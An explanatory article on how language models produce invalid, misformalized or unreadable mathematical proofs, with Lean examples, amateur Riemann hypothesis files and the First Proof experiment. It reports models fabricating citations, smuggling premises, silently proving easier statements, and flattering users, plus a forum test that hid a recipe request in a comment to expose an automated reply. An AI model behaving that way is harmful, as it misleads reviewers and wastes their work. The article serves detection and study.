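# Invalid, misstated and unreadable proofs from language models, and how mathematicians detect them

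## What counts as a proof, and how a machine checks one

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, the theorem, from axioms and previously proved theorems. For most of the history of mathematics, people wrote and checked every proof. Since about 2025, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have written proofs too. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) described some projects in which a program formulates a conjecture, proves it and verifies the proof with little human help, and others in which a mathematician reaches a result through long conversations with a chatbot. By September 2026, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 24 other Fields Medal winners had signed a declaration that models can solve major open problems in many fields. Tao published it in *A Severe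 Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Models also produce a great many wrong proofs, and some correct ones that do not prove what they appear to prove. Sorting them requires knowing what a proof must contain and how much of the checking a computer can do.

### Proofs for readers and proofs for computers

About a century ago, the German mathematician David Hilbert defined exactly what a proof is. Nesterov (2026) gives a version of this definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, where a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by the one permitted rule: if Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ" are already in the list, Aᵢ may be added. The last statement is the theorem. Checking such a list takes patience but no insight. The proofs mathematicians publish look little like these lists, and Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford,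 calls the notion that their papers meet this standard "a convenient lie".

In practice, according to *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022), mathematicians define a proof as a sequence of arguments that "convinces an educated reader". This definition connects to the formal one because a reader can ask why any step holds, the author can answer with smaller steps, and in principle the questions stop only at the axioms. Saunders Mac Lane, whom Hamami quotes in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (2019), turned this into a working rule: a written proof is a sketch detailed enough that translating it into a formal proof is routine.

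A proof of this kind, called a natural-language proof, can be very short. For example, here is a proof that if n is an even whole number, then m × n is even for every whole number m. Since n is even, n = k + k for some whole number k. So m × n = m × k + m × k, which is even. The argument depends on the rule that m × (k + k) equals m × k + m × k, but an author would leave this unstated because readers can follow the proof without it.

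A formal proof, as Hales describes it in *Formal Proof* (2008), traces every inference back to the axioms, even where the translation from intuition into logic is routine. Hales's smallest example is 1 + 1 = 2. If S(x) is the number after x, then 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). The proof is 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2, and its middle steps apply the definition of addition twice. Longer proofs soon need more steps than a person can write or check. Hales cites a calculation that the number 1 takes over four trillion symbols to write out in the foundational system of Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians. Present-day systems have more practical foundations, and a computer does the bookkeeping. Formal proofs are still longer than ordinary ones, by a ratio that the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn found to be stable from proof to proof.

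The steps that natural-language proofs leave out can also hide errors. Hales points out that Euclid's first proposition assumes that two circles must intersect if each passes through the other's centre, which Euclid's axioms do not justify. That gap did no harm, because the circles do intersect. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reviewer then found a significant flaw, and Wiles needed another year to repair it, as Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts. A routine omission can look just like an unproved claim that the conclusion depends on, and a reader can only tell them apart by trying to fill in the missing steps.

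### One theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant: people write formal proofs in it, and it checks them. Here is the claim about even numbers in Lean, in a version that adapts an example from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*:

```
theorem even_product (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨m * k, by rw [hk, mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two natural numbers m and n, adds the hypothesis h that n is even, and ends with the conclusion that m * n is even. The rest is the proof. Its first line uses the hypothesis to obtain a number k with n = k + k, and labels that equation hk. The next line gives m * k as the number that, added to itself, equals m * n. To justify this, the proof replaces n by k + k and applies `mul_add`, the rule for multiplying out a bracket. The natural-language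 proof left this rule to the reader, but Lean rejects the proof without it.

Both `mul_add` and the definition of `Even` come from Mathlib, the shared library that most Lean proofs build on. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* counts 285,000 theorems, many of them automatically generated, and 135,000 definitions, the work of 770 contributors. An author who builds on Mathlib can cite its lemmas instead of starting from scratch, but also adopts its definitions, so "even" in the theorem above means what Mathlib's `Even` defines it to mean.

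Commands such as `obtain` and `rw` are tactics, small programs that assemble the steps of a proof. Tactics can have bugs, so Lean makes every tactic produce a full proof in the system's basic logic, which a much smaller program, the kernel, then checks. In that logic a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a program does not add a number to a word. The kernel does nothing else, according to the Lean reference manual, so a faulty tactic cannot make it accept a false theorem. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore does not need to trust the proof's author, whether human or machine. But the kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one, discovered by Ramana Kumar, that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, according to the release notes of Lean (2026).

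The kernel establishes that a theorem follows from axioms, and Lean lets anyone declare new axioms. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual warns with an example in which an author declares a falsehood as an axiom and Lean then accepts a one-line proof of 2 = 5. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one selects an element from any non-empty collection, and one turns related objects into equal ones when mathematicians group them into classes.

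The placeholder `sorry` brings in another axiom, from which anything follows. Authors type it in place of an unproved step so that they can work on the rest. If `sorry` replaced the last line of the proof above, Lean would still accept the theorem, with a warning. *Mathematics in Lean* states Fermat's Last Theorem in a short definition and then "proves" it with `sorry`, which the book calls cheating. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, even indirectly, so it exposes a `sorry` left in any lemma the proof uses. A Lean certificate is a complete formal proof that other people can recheck in this way. The Lean community has stricter audits for certificates from sources it does not trust.

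### Why fluent text is no sign of validity

A language model writes a proof the same way it writes any other text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes which tokens are likely to come next given the text so far, and adds one of them. Its developers have trained it on enormous quantities of text, including mathematical papers, and then on problems whose answers a program could grade. Current models usually write out long stretches of working before they answer, and some run drafts through Lean and revise them in response to the errors. All this makes a correct argument far more likely than it was a few years ago. But when a model writes in ordinary prose without an outside check, nothing in the procedure prevents it from claiming that a step follows when it does not.

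Bad writing used to be a clue that a human author's proof might be bad. Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasize the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal." Flawed machine proofs often look perfect on the surface. Their errors are subtle until someone spots them, and then they turn out to be "really stupid", as Tao put it in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*. He added that no human would have made them. Referees have long saved time by skimming what looks routine and slowing down where the author seems unsure, but they can't rely on that shortcut with machine proofs.

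Human proofs are also more reliable than their text alone would suggest. In *Discussion*, a forum thread that Kevin Buzzard opened in 2025, the mathematician Emily Riehl argued that readers can often supply a missing argument, and that a theorem is often true even when its written proof contains a mistake, because the author understood more than the paper records. Riehl proposed a deliberately higher standard for machine-written mathematics, which would have to be formally verified to be accepted. Timothy Chow, another participant, replied that human proofs can't be clearly separated from machine ones. Chow also expected the rule to reward lying, since authors could avoid months of work with a proof assistant by hiding a model's help. That second objection is much weaker now that models write Lean themselves. The Lean project's website lists a series of machine-written formalizations from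 2026.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, and it extends in exactly one smooth way to every other complex number except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

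The zeros matter because their location controls how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis stayed open until November 2026. Mathlib has contained a formal statement of it for some years. Apart from details of notation and the order of the conditions, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) gives it as follows:

```
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) → riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
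```

In words, for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition that s is not 1 is there because Mathlib gives ζ a value at 1, where it is mathematically undefined. Working with partly defined functions is awkward in Lean, so Mathlib assigns them arbitrary "junk" values at the points where they are undefined; 1/0, for instance, is 0. *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) calls the history of the condition "somewhat embarrassing". Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis did not exclude s = 1, and Buzzard, who works at Imperial College London, and J. Ellenberg noticed the danger. If the junk value of ζ(1) were 0, then s = 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Nobody knew the value, because it followed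 from conventions earlier in the construction and nobody had chosen it. A delicate calculation gave (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant, or about −0.98, so the first version had by luck been equivalent to the real hypothesis.

### Four outcomes short of success

The simplest failure is an invalid argument, which depends on a claim that is false or unproved. Such an argument neither proves nor refutes the theorem. Someone has to read a natural-language proof to find the bad step, whereas the kernel finds it in a formal proof.

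A valid proof can also prove a different statement from the one intended. Loeffler and Stoll warned that an AI system might exploit an oversight in an uninteresting corner case and prove a "superficially similar but much easier statement", leading mathematicians to believe that the conjecture itself was settled. A formal statement that doesn't match the original problem is called a misformalization. The kernel can't detect one because it checks only whether the theorem has a valid proof. The Lean manual stresses that what the statement means is a separate question, so somebody who knows the problem has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on. Natural-language proofs can go wrong in the same way when a model picks the easier reading of an ambiguous question.

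Other proofs are valid and answer the right question, but repeat a result already in the literature. This has happened often with the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that vary widely in difficulty and importance. Many AI solutions to them turned out to be less original than they first appeared, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Only a search of the literature can expose a false claim that the model did something new.

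The last outcome is a valid, new proof that nobody can read. Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Buzzard told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only one part, and that people were "very upset" when a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, though the proof is now in textbooks. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the goal of academic mathematics is understanding rather than answers, partly for the practical reason that people who lack understanding cannot work out which answers they need. Tao added in the forum thread that the human search for a proof, including failed attempts, shapes how authors present it, and that a machine's proof can pass every test without containing any of that insight. The four-colour theorem is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because mathematicians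 had themselves divided the problem into cases and written the programs that went through them, so they could explain why the cases were enough. When a model finds, writes and formalizes a proof, there may be nobody who can give that kind of explanation.

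## Amateur proofs of the Riemann hypothesis written with chatbots, 2025

The Riemann hypothesis has long attracted amateurs, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof. It was still unproved in 2025, but by then a chatbot could turn a vague idea into something that looked like a research paper, or into pages of Lean. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, observed that outsiders to mathematics were starting to see Lean as a way to show that their proofs are correct. Some of them posted their files on the Lean community's forum, where experienced users read the code and reported what they found. In several of these threads the readers only suspected that a chatbot had been used, while other documents name one on the title page.

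### The Zeta Resonator

Many of these documents borrow from physics, which has a legitimate place in this subject. Each nontrivial zero can be written as 1/2 + iγ, where γ may be complex, and the Riemann hypothesis is that every γ is real. A self-adjoint operator, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a symmetric matrix, has only real eigenvalues, and physicists use such operators in quantum mechanics to represent energy and other measurable quantities. So defining a self-adjoint operator and proving that every γ is one of its eigenvalues would prove the hypothesis. Mathematicians call this the Hilbert–Pólya approach, and nobody had made it work by 2025.

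In April 2025 the forum thread *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2025) announced an operator of this kind, the "Zeta Resonator", with a Lean proof in 17 modules. The post had check marks beside "No sorry" and "Compiles fully in Lean 4.2". David Loeffler, who had helped to build Mathlib's theory of the zeta function, replied within four hours and listed three errors, each of which invalidated the proof.

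The file's final claim was a definition of type `Prop`, which in Lean states a proposition without proving it. The proposition was that certain numbers, constructed by the author to lie on the critical line (the line of real part 1/2), are zeros of zeta. This isn't the Riemann hypothesis, because it allows other zeros elsewhere, and mathematicians already knew that some zeros lie on the line. The code leading up to the claim also declared its hard steps as axioms, which Loeffler called cheating just as much as `sorry`.

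Nor did the file compile. About thirty lines into a project of more than a thousand, it took the derivative of a function on the positive real numbers. Mathlib's derivative only accepts functions on a field, where every number has a negative, so Lean rejects the line. Loeffler was fairly sure that no version of Mathlib had ever accepted it, and suspected a deliberate attempt to mislead. Mario Carneiro, another reader, wondered instead whether it was "LLM slop", and Loeffler agreed that this was the likelier guess. The author, who did not mention a chatbot, conceded the errors, denied any intent to mislead and posted several new versions the same day. One of them contained a theorem with the right name. Here it is above an honest placeholder from a list of open problems by the American Institute of Mathematics:

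```
theorem zeta_resonator_proves_RH : True := by trivial
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

Lean checks a proof against the statement after the colon, whatever the theorem is called. The upper line therefore proves only `True`, which holds by definition. The lower line has the correct formal statement, the one that Loeffler and Stoll describe, but no proof.

### Ways to have no sorry and no proof

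In May 2025 the author of *MENTA v6* (2025) announced a Lean proof, "verified without sorry", that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to another condition. An equivalence wouldn't settle the hypothesis, but a real one could be useful. Michael Rothgang, a Mathlib contributor, opened the files and found many uses of `admit`, which is a synonym for `sorry`, along with these two definitions:

```
noncomputable def zeta (s : ℂ) : ℂ := 0
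noncomputable def chi (s : ℂ) : ℂ := 1
```

Programmers call such definitions stubs, placeholders that let the rest of the code compile. These stubs set ζ to 0 and χ to 1, so the functional equation ζ(s) = χ(s)ζ(1 − s), which takes work to prove for the real zeta function, becomes 0 = 1 × 0. They also make the Riemann hypothesis false, because s = 2 becomes a zero with real part 2. When the author replied that version 6 had replaced the stubs, Johan Commelin pointed to a file in version 6 and said that its definitions should make the hypothesis very easy to disprove.

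Commelin addressed that message to a "robot". Another reader hid a request for a chocolate cake recipe in a long, friendly comment, hoping to expose an automated reply. The reply included warm thanks and mentioned the recipe, so the test was inconclusive. The author, a Spanish speaker, denied using AI for the mathematics and said they had used help only to put their ideas into English.

The next MENTA release came with the assurance that it "builds with `lake build`". Lake is the program that compiles Lean projects, and it compiles only the files specified by a project's configuration. Rothgang found that some necessary files were missing and that the configuration did not mention Mathlib, so the command had essentially nothing to compile. Readers of the Zeta Resonator had met the same problem. In *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof* (2025), a thread about a different famous problem, Eric Wieser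 complained of having to explain repeatedly that a build can succeed without compiling the files in question. After readers repaired the imports in that project, Lean reported 32 errors, and an early step depended on 2 being at most 3/2.

A file can also compile, contain no `sorry` and add no axioms, and still assume what it needs. In September 2025 the author of *Request build/review* (2025) asked forum members to confirm a project with "no new axioms, no sorries" and a theorem called `RH`. Ruben Van de Velde asked what the author claimed to have proved, "in simple prose", and got no direct answer. Robin Arnez then read the theorem and found that it was mathematically trivial and assumed a symmetry between s and 1 − s. With such a symmetry, ruling out zeros on one side of the critical line rules them out on the other. But the zeta function doesn't have it: ζ(−2) is 0, while ζ(3) is about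 1.202. Nobody could therefore apply the theorem to zeta. (A modified function, the completed zeta function, does have the symmetry, which is why real proofs take care over which of the two they mean.)

The Lean command `#print axioms` does not list a theorem's hypotheses, because they are part of the theorem rather than of the system's foundations. A company called AIX Global Innovations relied on that command in September 2026, when it released a Lean package that it said solved all six open Millennium Prize problems. Ivezic (2026), in *AIX Global Innovations Claims to Have Solved All Six Millennium Prize Problems*, found that the Riemann theorem had a premise named `corr`, which matches every nontrivial zero with a point in the spectrum of an operator. Proving this match is the hard part of the Hilbert–Pólya approach. The company attributed it to 18 minutes of quantum computing, at a cost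 of $1,728, and supplied no proof. Its own audit script had labelled the theorem "conditional". Ivezic noted that a theorem stating "given a proof of P, P is true" also has a clean axiom report.

Assuming something unproved is fine if the author says so. In August 2025 a newcomer posted *Weil Positivity Criterion* (2025), a file that GPT-5 had generated and the newcomer had lightly edited, and asked whether it correctly stated a known equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis. It didn't quite do so, because most of the objects were `opaque`, meaning that the file gave their types but not their definitions, and the equivalence itself was an axiom. Matt Diamond showed how to define a nontrivial zero in one line and noted that Mathlib probably had some of the other objects already. He also suggested stating the equivalence as a proposition that later theorems could list among their hypotheses, so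 that anyone reading those theorems could see the assumption. The exchange was friendly and took three substantive posts, mainly because the newcomer had asked a question instead of announcing a result.

### Replacing new words by their definitions

"Zeta Resonator" is a coined term, as are "structural prime" and "registry silence", which come up below. Coining terms isn't a fault in itself, since mathematicians do it constantly and it is sometimes their main achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem whose statement and proof were straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to express.

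The project behind *Request build/review* later produced a well-defined new term, `ZeroData`. The project's author had asked an experienced Lean user for help, and in January 2026 that collaborator presented their joint work in *Repository for formalizations related to RH/zeta* (2026), acknowledging the `sorry`s that remained. One result is Hadamard's factorization theorem, which writes certain functions as products over their zeros, much as a polynomial factors into terms (x − a). The proof uses `ZeroData`, a structure containing a list of the function's nonzero zeros with their multiplicities, a guarantee that only finitely many lie in any disc, and the order of the zero at 0, if there is one. Replacing the name with this definition would not affect the theorem.

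This suggests a test for any proof with unfamiliar vocabulary. A reader can replace each coined term with its definition, do the same for any coined terms in the definitions until only standard words are left, and then check whether an argument remains.

As a constructed example, suppose someone tries to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number n greater than 2 is a sum of two primes. They call n "prime-balanced" if the primes below n are symmetric about n/2. They argue that the primes are not biased toward either side of the midpoint, so every even n is prime-balanced. They conclude that a prime p below n has a mirror image n − p that is also prime, and since p + (n − p) = n, Goldbach's conjecture is true.

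For n = 10, the primes below n are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their mirror images are 8, 7, 5 and 3. Since 8 isn't prime, 10 is not prime-balanced. Neither is any other even number greater than 2. If n is greater than 4, the mirror image of 2 is n − 2, an even number greater than 2, and for n = 4 the prime 3 reflects to 1. The author might reply that 2 is a special case and only the odd primes need to be symmetric. Then 10 is prime-balanced, but 12 is not, because 3 reflects to 9, even though 12 = 5 + 7. Or the author might say that "symmetric" meant only that some prime reflects to a prime. But then "n is prime-balanced" means that n − p is prime for some prime p, which is Goldbach's conjecture for n. So the claim that every even n is prime-balanced is either false or the very statement to be proved, and the argument seems to work only if the reader doesn't settle on one meaning.

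The weaker meaning even gives a valid Lean theorem:

```
def PrimeBalanced (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : PrimeBalanced n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := h
```

The proof is the single letter `h`, the name of a hypothesis that already states the conclusion. It uses no `sorry` and no new axiom. A reader could easily miss the circularity in a long file where the definition is hundreds of lines away from the theorem.

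*The Dissolution of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2025), a Lean file on the open archive Zenodo, claims that the Riemann hypothesis is meaningless because the Euler product fails. The Euler product formula says that for s with real part greater than 1, ζ(s) is the product of the factors 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p. The author argues that 1 is "structurally prime", so the product includes the factor 1/(1 − 1) = 1/0 and "crashes". The file, which the author reports builds with "zero errors — zero sorry", defines a structural prime as a number that is either 1 or an odd prime. With this definition written out, its final theorem states that 31 − 29 = 2; that 1 is either 1 or an odd prime; that 2 is neither; that 1/(1 − 1) = 1/0; and that every natural number can be written in exactly one way as k + k or k + k + 1. These statements are all true, but none of them mentions zeta. The equation 1/(1 −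 1) = 1/0 doesn't express a crash, because Lean assigns 1/0 the junk value 0 and both sides are therefore 0. The Euler product is a theorem about ordinary primes, so calling 1 a structural prime doesn't affect it.

### Four faults that look alike

In prose, the substitution often stops at the first step because a term has no definition. *The Riemann Hypothesis Resolution* (2026), whose Zenodo record includes Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among its researchers' affiliations, describes zeta in its abstract as a "bilateral interference audit measuring phase-tension between manifold sides" and says that a zero produces "registry silence". Established mathematics has no method for computing the phase-tension at a given s, so readers can't determine whether the claims about it are true. Lean doesn't allow this, because every name in a file must have a definition or appear openly as an axiom or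 an opaque constant. This is one reason bad Lean files tend to contain stubs and convenient hypotheses instead.

A term's definition can also contain the conclusion, as in the weak version of "prime-balanced". The same abstract claims, for example, that a zero with real part x needs equal weights on both sides of the manifold, so that x = 1 − x and x = 1/2. Here "equal weights" just means "real part 1/2", so the argument assumes the Riemann hypothesis. The abstract then rules out a zero with real part 0.6 because its weight would have to balance one at 0.4. But the known symmetry of the nontrivial zeros allows such a pair, since a zero at 0.6 + it would imply another at 0.4 + it. The difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis is to show that no such pairs exist.

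Standard terms need a different check, which is whether the author has followed their definitions. Lean catches errors of this kind, such as the derivative on the positive reals in the Zeta Resonator. It also catches false rules if someone runs it on them. A file that *Request build/review* had excluded from its build contained the rule that the absolute value of zˢ is |z| raised to the real part of s. This holds for positive real z, but Arnez disproved the general version in a few lines of Lean by taking z = s = i, where zˢ is about 0.208 and the rule gives 1.

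Analogies with physics are harder to judge because real mathematics uses them too. In the Hilbert–Pólya approach, eigenvalues correspond to the numbers γ and the operator's self-adjointness corresponds to their being real, so a mathematician knows what to prove. *A Computational Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (October 13, 2025) uses the same vocabulary but lacks this correspondence. Its title page lists Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, models from xAI and Google, ahead of the name DULA. The paper introduces a "Symmetric Inclusion Operator" and reports that its eigenvalues, after a transformation, reproduce the first 500 zeros with a typical error of about 0.3.

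The paper prints its program, so anyone can check where the agreement comes from. The program first gets the 500 zeros from a standard numerical library. It averages neighbouring zeros in pairs, does the same with the eigenvalues, and draws a smooth curve, called a spline, through the points that match one list to the other. A spline passes through all its points, so reading the averages back off the curve returns them exactly, whatever the eigenvalues were. After that the program uses only the zeros. Replacing the eigenvalues with 1, 2, 3 and so on would produce the same error, which arises in a later step that puts the differences between neighbouring zeros in the wrong order. The error of 0.3 also isn't small, since zeros in this range are only about 1.6 apart on average. Even a perfect match would not establish anything about the infinitely many other zeros.

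The paper then introduces a "Prime Uncertainty Principle". In quantum mechanics, the uncertainty principle is a theorem about the spread of results when physicists measure position and momentum. The paper replaces one of these spreads with the error of its curve fit, although nobody has measured anything and no theorem connects a fitting error to the gaps between primes. The constant in the principle is 1/4. One of the three justifications for this value is that the Riemann hypothesis contributes a factor of 1/2 and arithmetic modulo 6 contributes another.

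A reader who knows little mathematics can expose all of this by replacing terms with their definitions, but doing so does not help them find a false step in a proof written in standard vocabulary.

### The cost of reading them

Seven forum members replied to the Zeta Resonator on the day it appeared, several of them to versions that its author had plainly never compiled. Rothgang told the author that anyone who posts unchecked chatbot output is asking other people to check it. Van de Velde saw one advantage, writing in the Collatz thread that someone used to have to read inscrutable PDFs before calling them nonsense, but "now you can just point out that the code doesn't compile". Rute wrote in December 2025 that cranks generally couldn't get Lean to compile. *The Dissolution of the Riemann Hypothesis* and the AIX package show why checking whether code compiles isn't enough.

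Rute wanted clearer public guidance on what counts as a Lean proof of an open problem. Kevin Buzzard replied that cranks would not read it because "they're just going to believe the LLM, which has been taught to be sycophantic". He is probably right about many of them, and a chatbot that praises every draft removes a discouragement that amateurs used to meet early on. But the person who posted *Request build/review* did listen, found a collaborator and produced theorems that other forum members offered to work on.

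Journals mostly receive proofs written in prose, which a compiler can't check. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, that several editors of mathematics journals "can tell you horror stories" about AI slop. Data & Society, a research institute, describes a chatbot that advised using an institutional email address to submit to arXiv, the archive where mathematicians post papers before publication. Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media that by October 2026 arXiv had begun to limit submissions, which had doubled in two years. The increase covers every field and includes good papers, so it doesn't measure the number of bogus proofs. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) reports that automated submissions led several journals to stop evaluating new manuscripts, and cites the editors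 of *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*. Williams said reviewers struggle to keep up partly because checking a convincing machine-written proof for errors is slow.

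## First Proof, February 2026: how fluent research-level proofs go wrong

A convincing machine-written proof can contain one false step among dozens of correct ones, all in standard vocabulary. First Proof, an experiment that eleven mathematicians ran in February 2026, produced a detailed public record of such errors. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from the mathematicians' own research, in fields from stochastic analysis to numerical linear algebra. Most were lemmas, minor theorems used to prove a larger one. Each contributor already had a proof of about five pages or less but had not put it online, so a model could not look it up.

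The group published the questions and encrypted answers on February 5, and invited anyone to try the questions with an AI system before the answers came out about a week later. According to the rules that Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) quote in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, the system had to work without mathematical ideas from people, and its proofs had to meet the standards of rigor and scholarship of published mathematics. Citations had to include precise statement numbers.

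The organizers ran their own tests with ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. They got confident proofs for every problem, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Tamara Kolda, who set the tenth, thought the best answer was better than her own solution because it needed less computation. She then searched for its main idea and found it in a 2016 paper that the answer had not cited. Each problem's setter wrote a short post-mortem of the best answers. These are unusually informative because the setters already knew where the difficulty lay.

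OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took part. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted the results as *First Proof?* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. A week later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI put the number at five or more (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and withdrew its proof of Problem 2. Its staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked for clarifications after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts, so this was not a clean test of what the model could do alone. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia generated solutions to six of the ten problems without human help, but Feng and colleagues, who developed it, ran two versions and used their own expertise to choose one solution per problem. Most of the experts the team consulted rated the six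 chosen solutions as correct, though they disagreed about Problem 8. Months later, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gave the same tallies, five for OpenAI and six for Aletheia.

### The proof that OpenAI withdrew

Problem 2 belongs to representation theory, which studies symmetry through groups of matrices. The matrices here have entries in a field such as the 5-adic numbers, where a number is small if a high power of 5 divides it. Given a representation Π of the invertible (n+1) × (n+1) matrices, the problem is to determine whether one function W, chosen for Π, works with every representation π of the invertible n × n matrices. W works with π if some function V belonging to π makes a certain integral of W against V finite and nonzero.

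OpenAI's proof picks W and shows that the integral then reduces to

∫ V(k) ψ(−Q kₙₙ) dk,

where k runs over certain matrices of 5-adic integers, kₙₙ is the bottom-right entry of k, and Q is a number that depends on π. Paul Nelson, who set the problem, accepted the same reduction when he read ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's attempt. What remains is to find a V for which this integral isn't zero. That is the hard part, because ψ takes complex values of absolute value 1 that point in different directions as k varies, so the contributions might cancel.

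The proof uses its Proposition 2.3 to avoid any cancellation. The proposition gives a V that equals 1 on a small patch of matrices and 0 on the rest of the relevant region. An averaging step then confines the integral to the patch. On the patch, ψ(−Q kₙₙ) is 1, so the integral equals the patch's volume, which is positive.

But no such V exists. Multiplying the matrix k by a nonzero number z multiplies V(k) by ω(z), where ω is the central character of π and is never zero. The patch contains the matrix w that swaps the last two coordinates, so V(w) = 1. Every matrix in the patch, after a normalization that makes no difference here, agrees with w up to multiples of 5. The matrix 2w does not, since 2 and 1 differ by 1, so it lies outside the patch and Proposition 2.3 requires V(2w) = 0. But V(2w) = ω(2)V(w) = ω(2) ≠ 0.

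Nelson raised this objection to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's attempt, which relied on a similar claim. When OpenAI withdrew its proof, it cited the official commentary and further analysis by outsiders but did not identify the bad step. Nelson's objection, however, directly refutes Proposition 2.3.

A reader could have become suspicious more simply, without knowing the literature behind Proposition 2.3, by trying the general argument on the smallest matrices (n = 1). In that case V is never zero on the region of integration, so no patch is possible. The proof treats n = 1 separately, as an "exceptional" case, and uses a different, sound argument about Gauss sums (sums of complex numbers on the unit circle). Nelson uses the same case to explain why the patch strategy can't work.

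### Citation fabrication

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the errors in the post-mortems into four types: citation fabrication, premise smuggling, silent reformulation of the problem, and local-to-global gaps. Citation fabrication means inventing a paper, lemma or attribution.

The clearest instances come from Problem 5, a question by Andrew Blumberg about the topology of objects with symmetries. Several answers cited nonexistent lemmas that they attributed to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and one attributed the result to a paper that does not exist. A search quickly exposes an invented paper, but an invented lemma in a famous paper is harder to notice because the search finds a real paper.

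Models also cite real sources for more than they contain. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, had posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of the answer to Problem 1. ChatGPT quoted the note and described it as containing a detailed proof. Hairer did not accept this, because mathematicians don't treat a rough sketch in an unpublished note as an established result.

These errors were common in slightly newer models as well. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a harness, code that calls one or more models repeatedly to write, criticize and revise a proof. When they ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 without a dedicated citation checker, a "high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs were faulty, though they give no figure. The faults included made-up theorem statements, wrong attributions, web addresses that led nowhere, and sources that did not contain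 the claim. In June 2026 Nature reported that models in First Proof's second round, which had paid referees, still hallucinated when told explicitly to check their references.

To check a citation properly, the reader opens the source, finds the numbered result, and compares it with the claim, hypothesis by hypothesis. A theorem about finite groups does not support a claim about all groups, and a theorem that some constant exists does not support a claim about its size. It also helps to read the source's proof, which may be only a sketch or a reference to another paper.

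OpenAI's Proposition 2.3 shows why the theorem number matters. The proof justifies the proposition as a translation, into the problem's notation, of a result in section 7 of a paper by E. M. Baruch on Bessel functions. Howe vectors, the functions in question, are a real tool, so a reader who checked only that would have been reassured. With a theorem number, the reader could have compared Baruch's statement with the proposition and looked for what the translation had changed.

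Software can do some of this, but a matching name is weak evidence that a citation is correct. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee wrote a program that looked up citations on arXiv and accepted one if an author's surname, or at least half the words of the title, matched a search result. It accepted one reference because it found a paper on gravitational waves whose author had the same surname. It also accepted a "J. H. Ravenel", though Ravenel's initials are D. C. An and colleagues instead require their checker to match the exact statement.

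### Premise smuggling

Citation checks can't find a false claim that has no citation. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee define premise smuggling as asserting a nontrivial claim without proof or source, usually phrased as background knowledge. It does the most damage when the conclusion doesn't follow without the claim.

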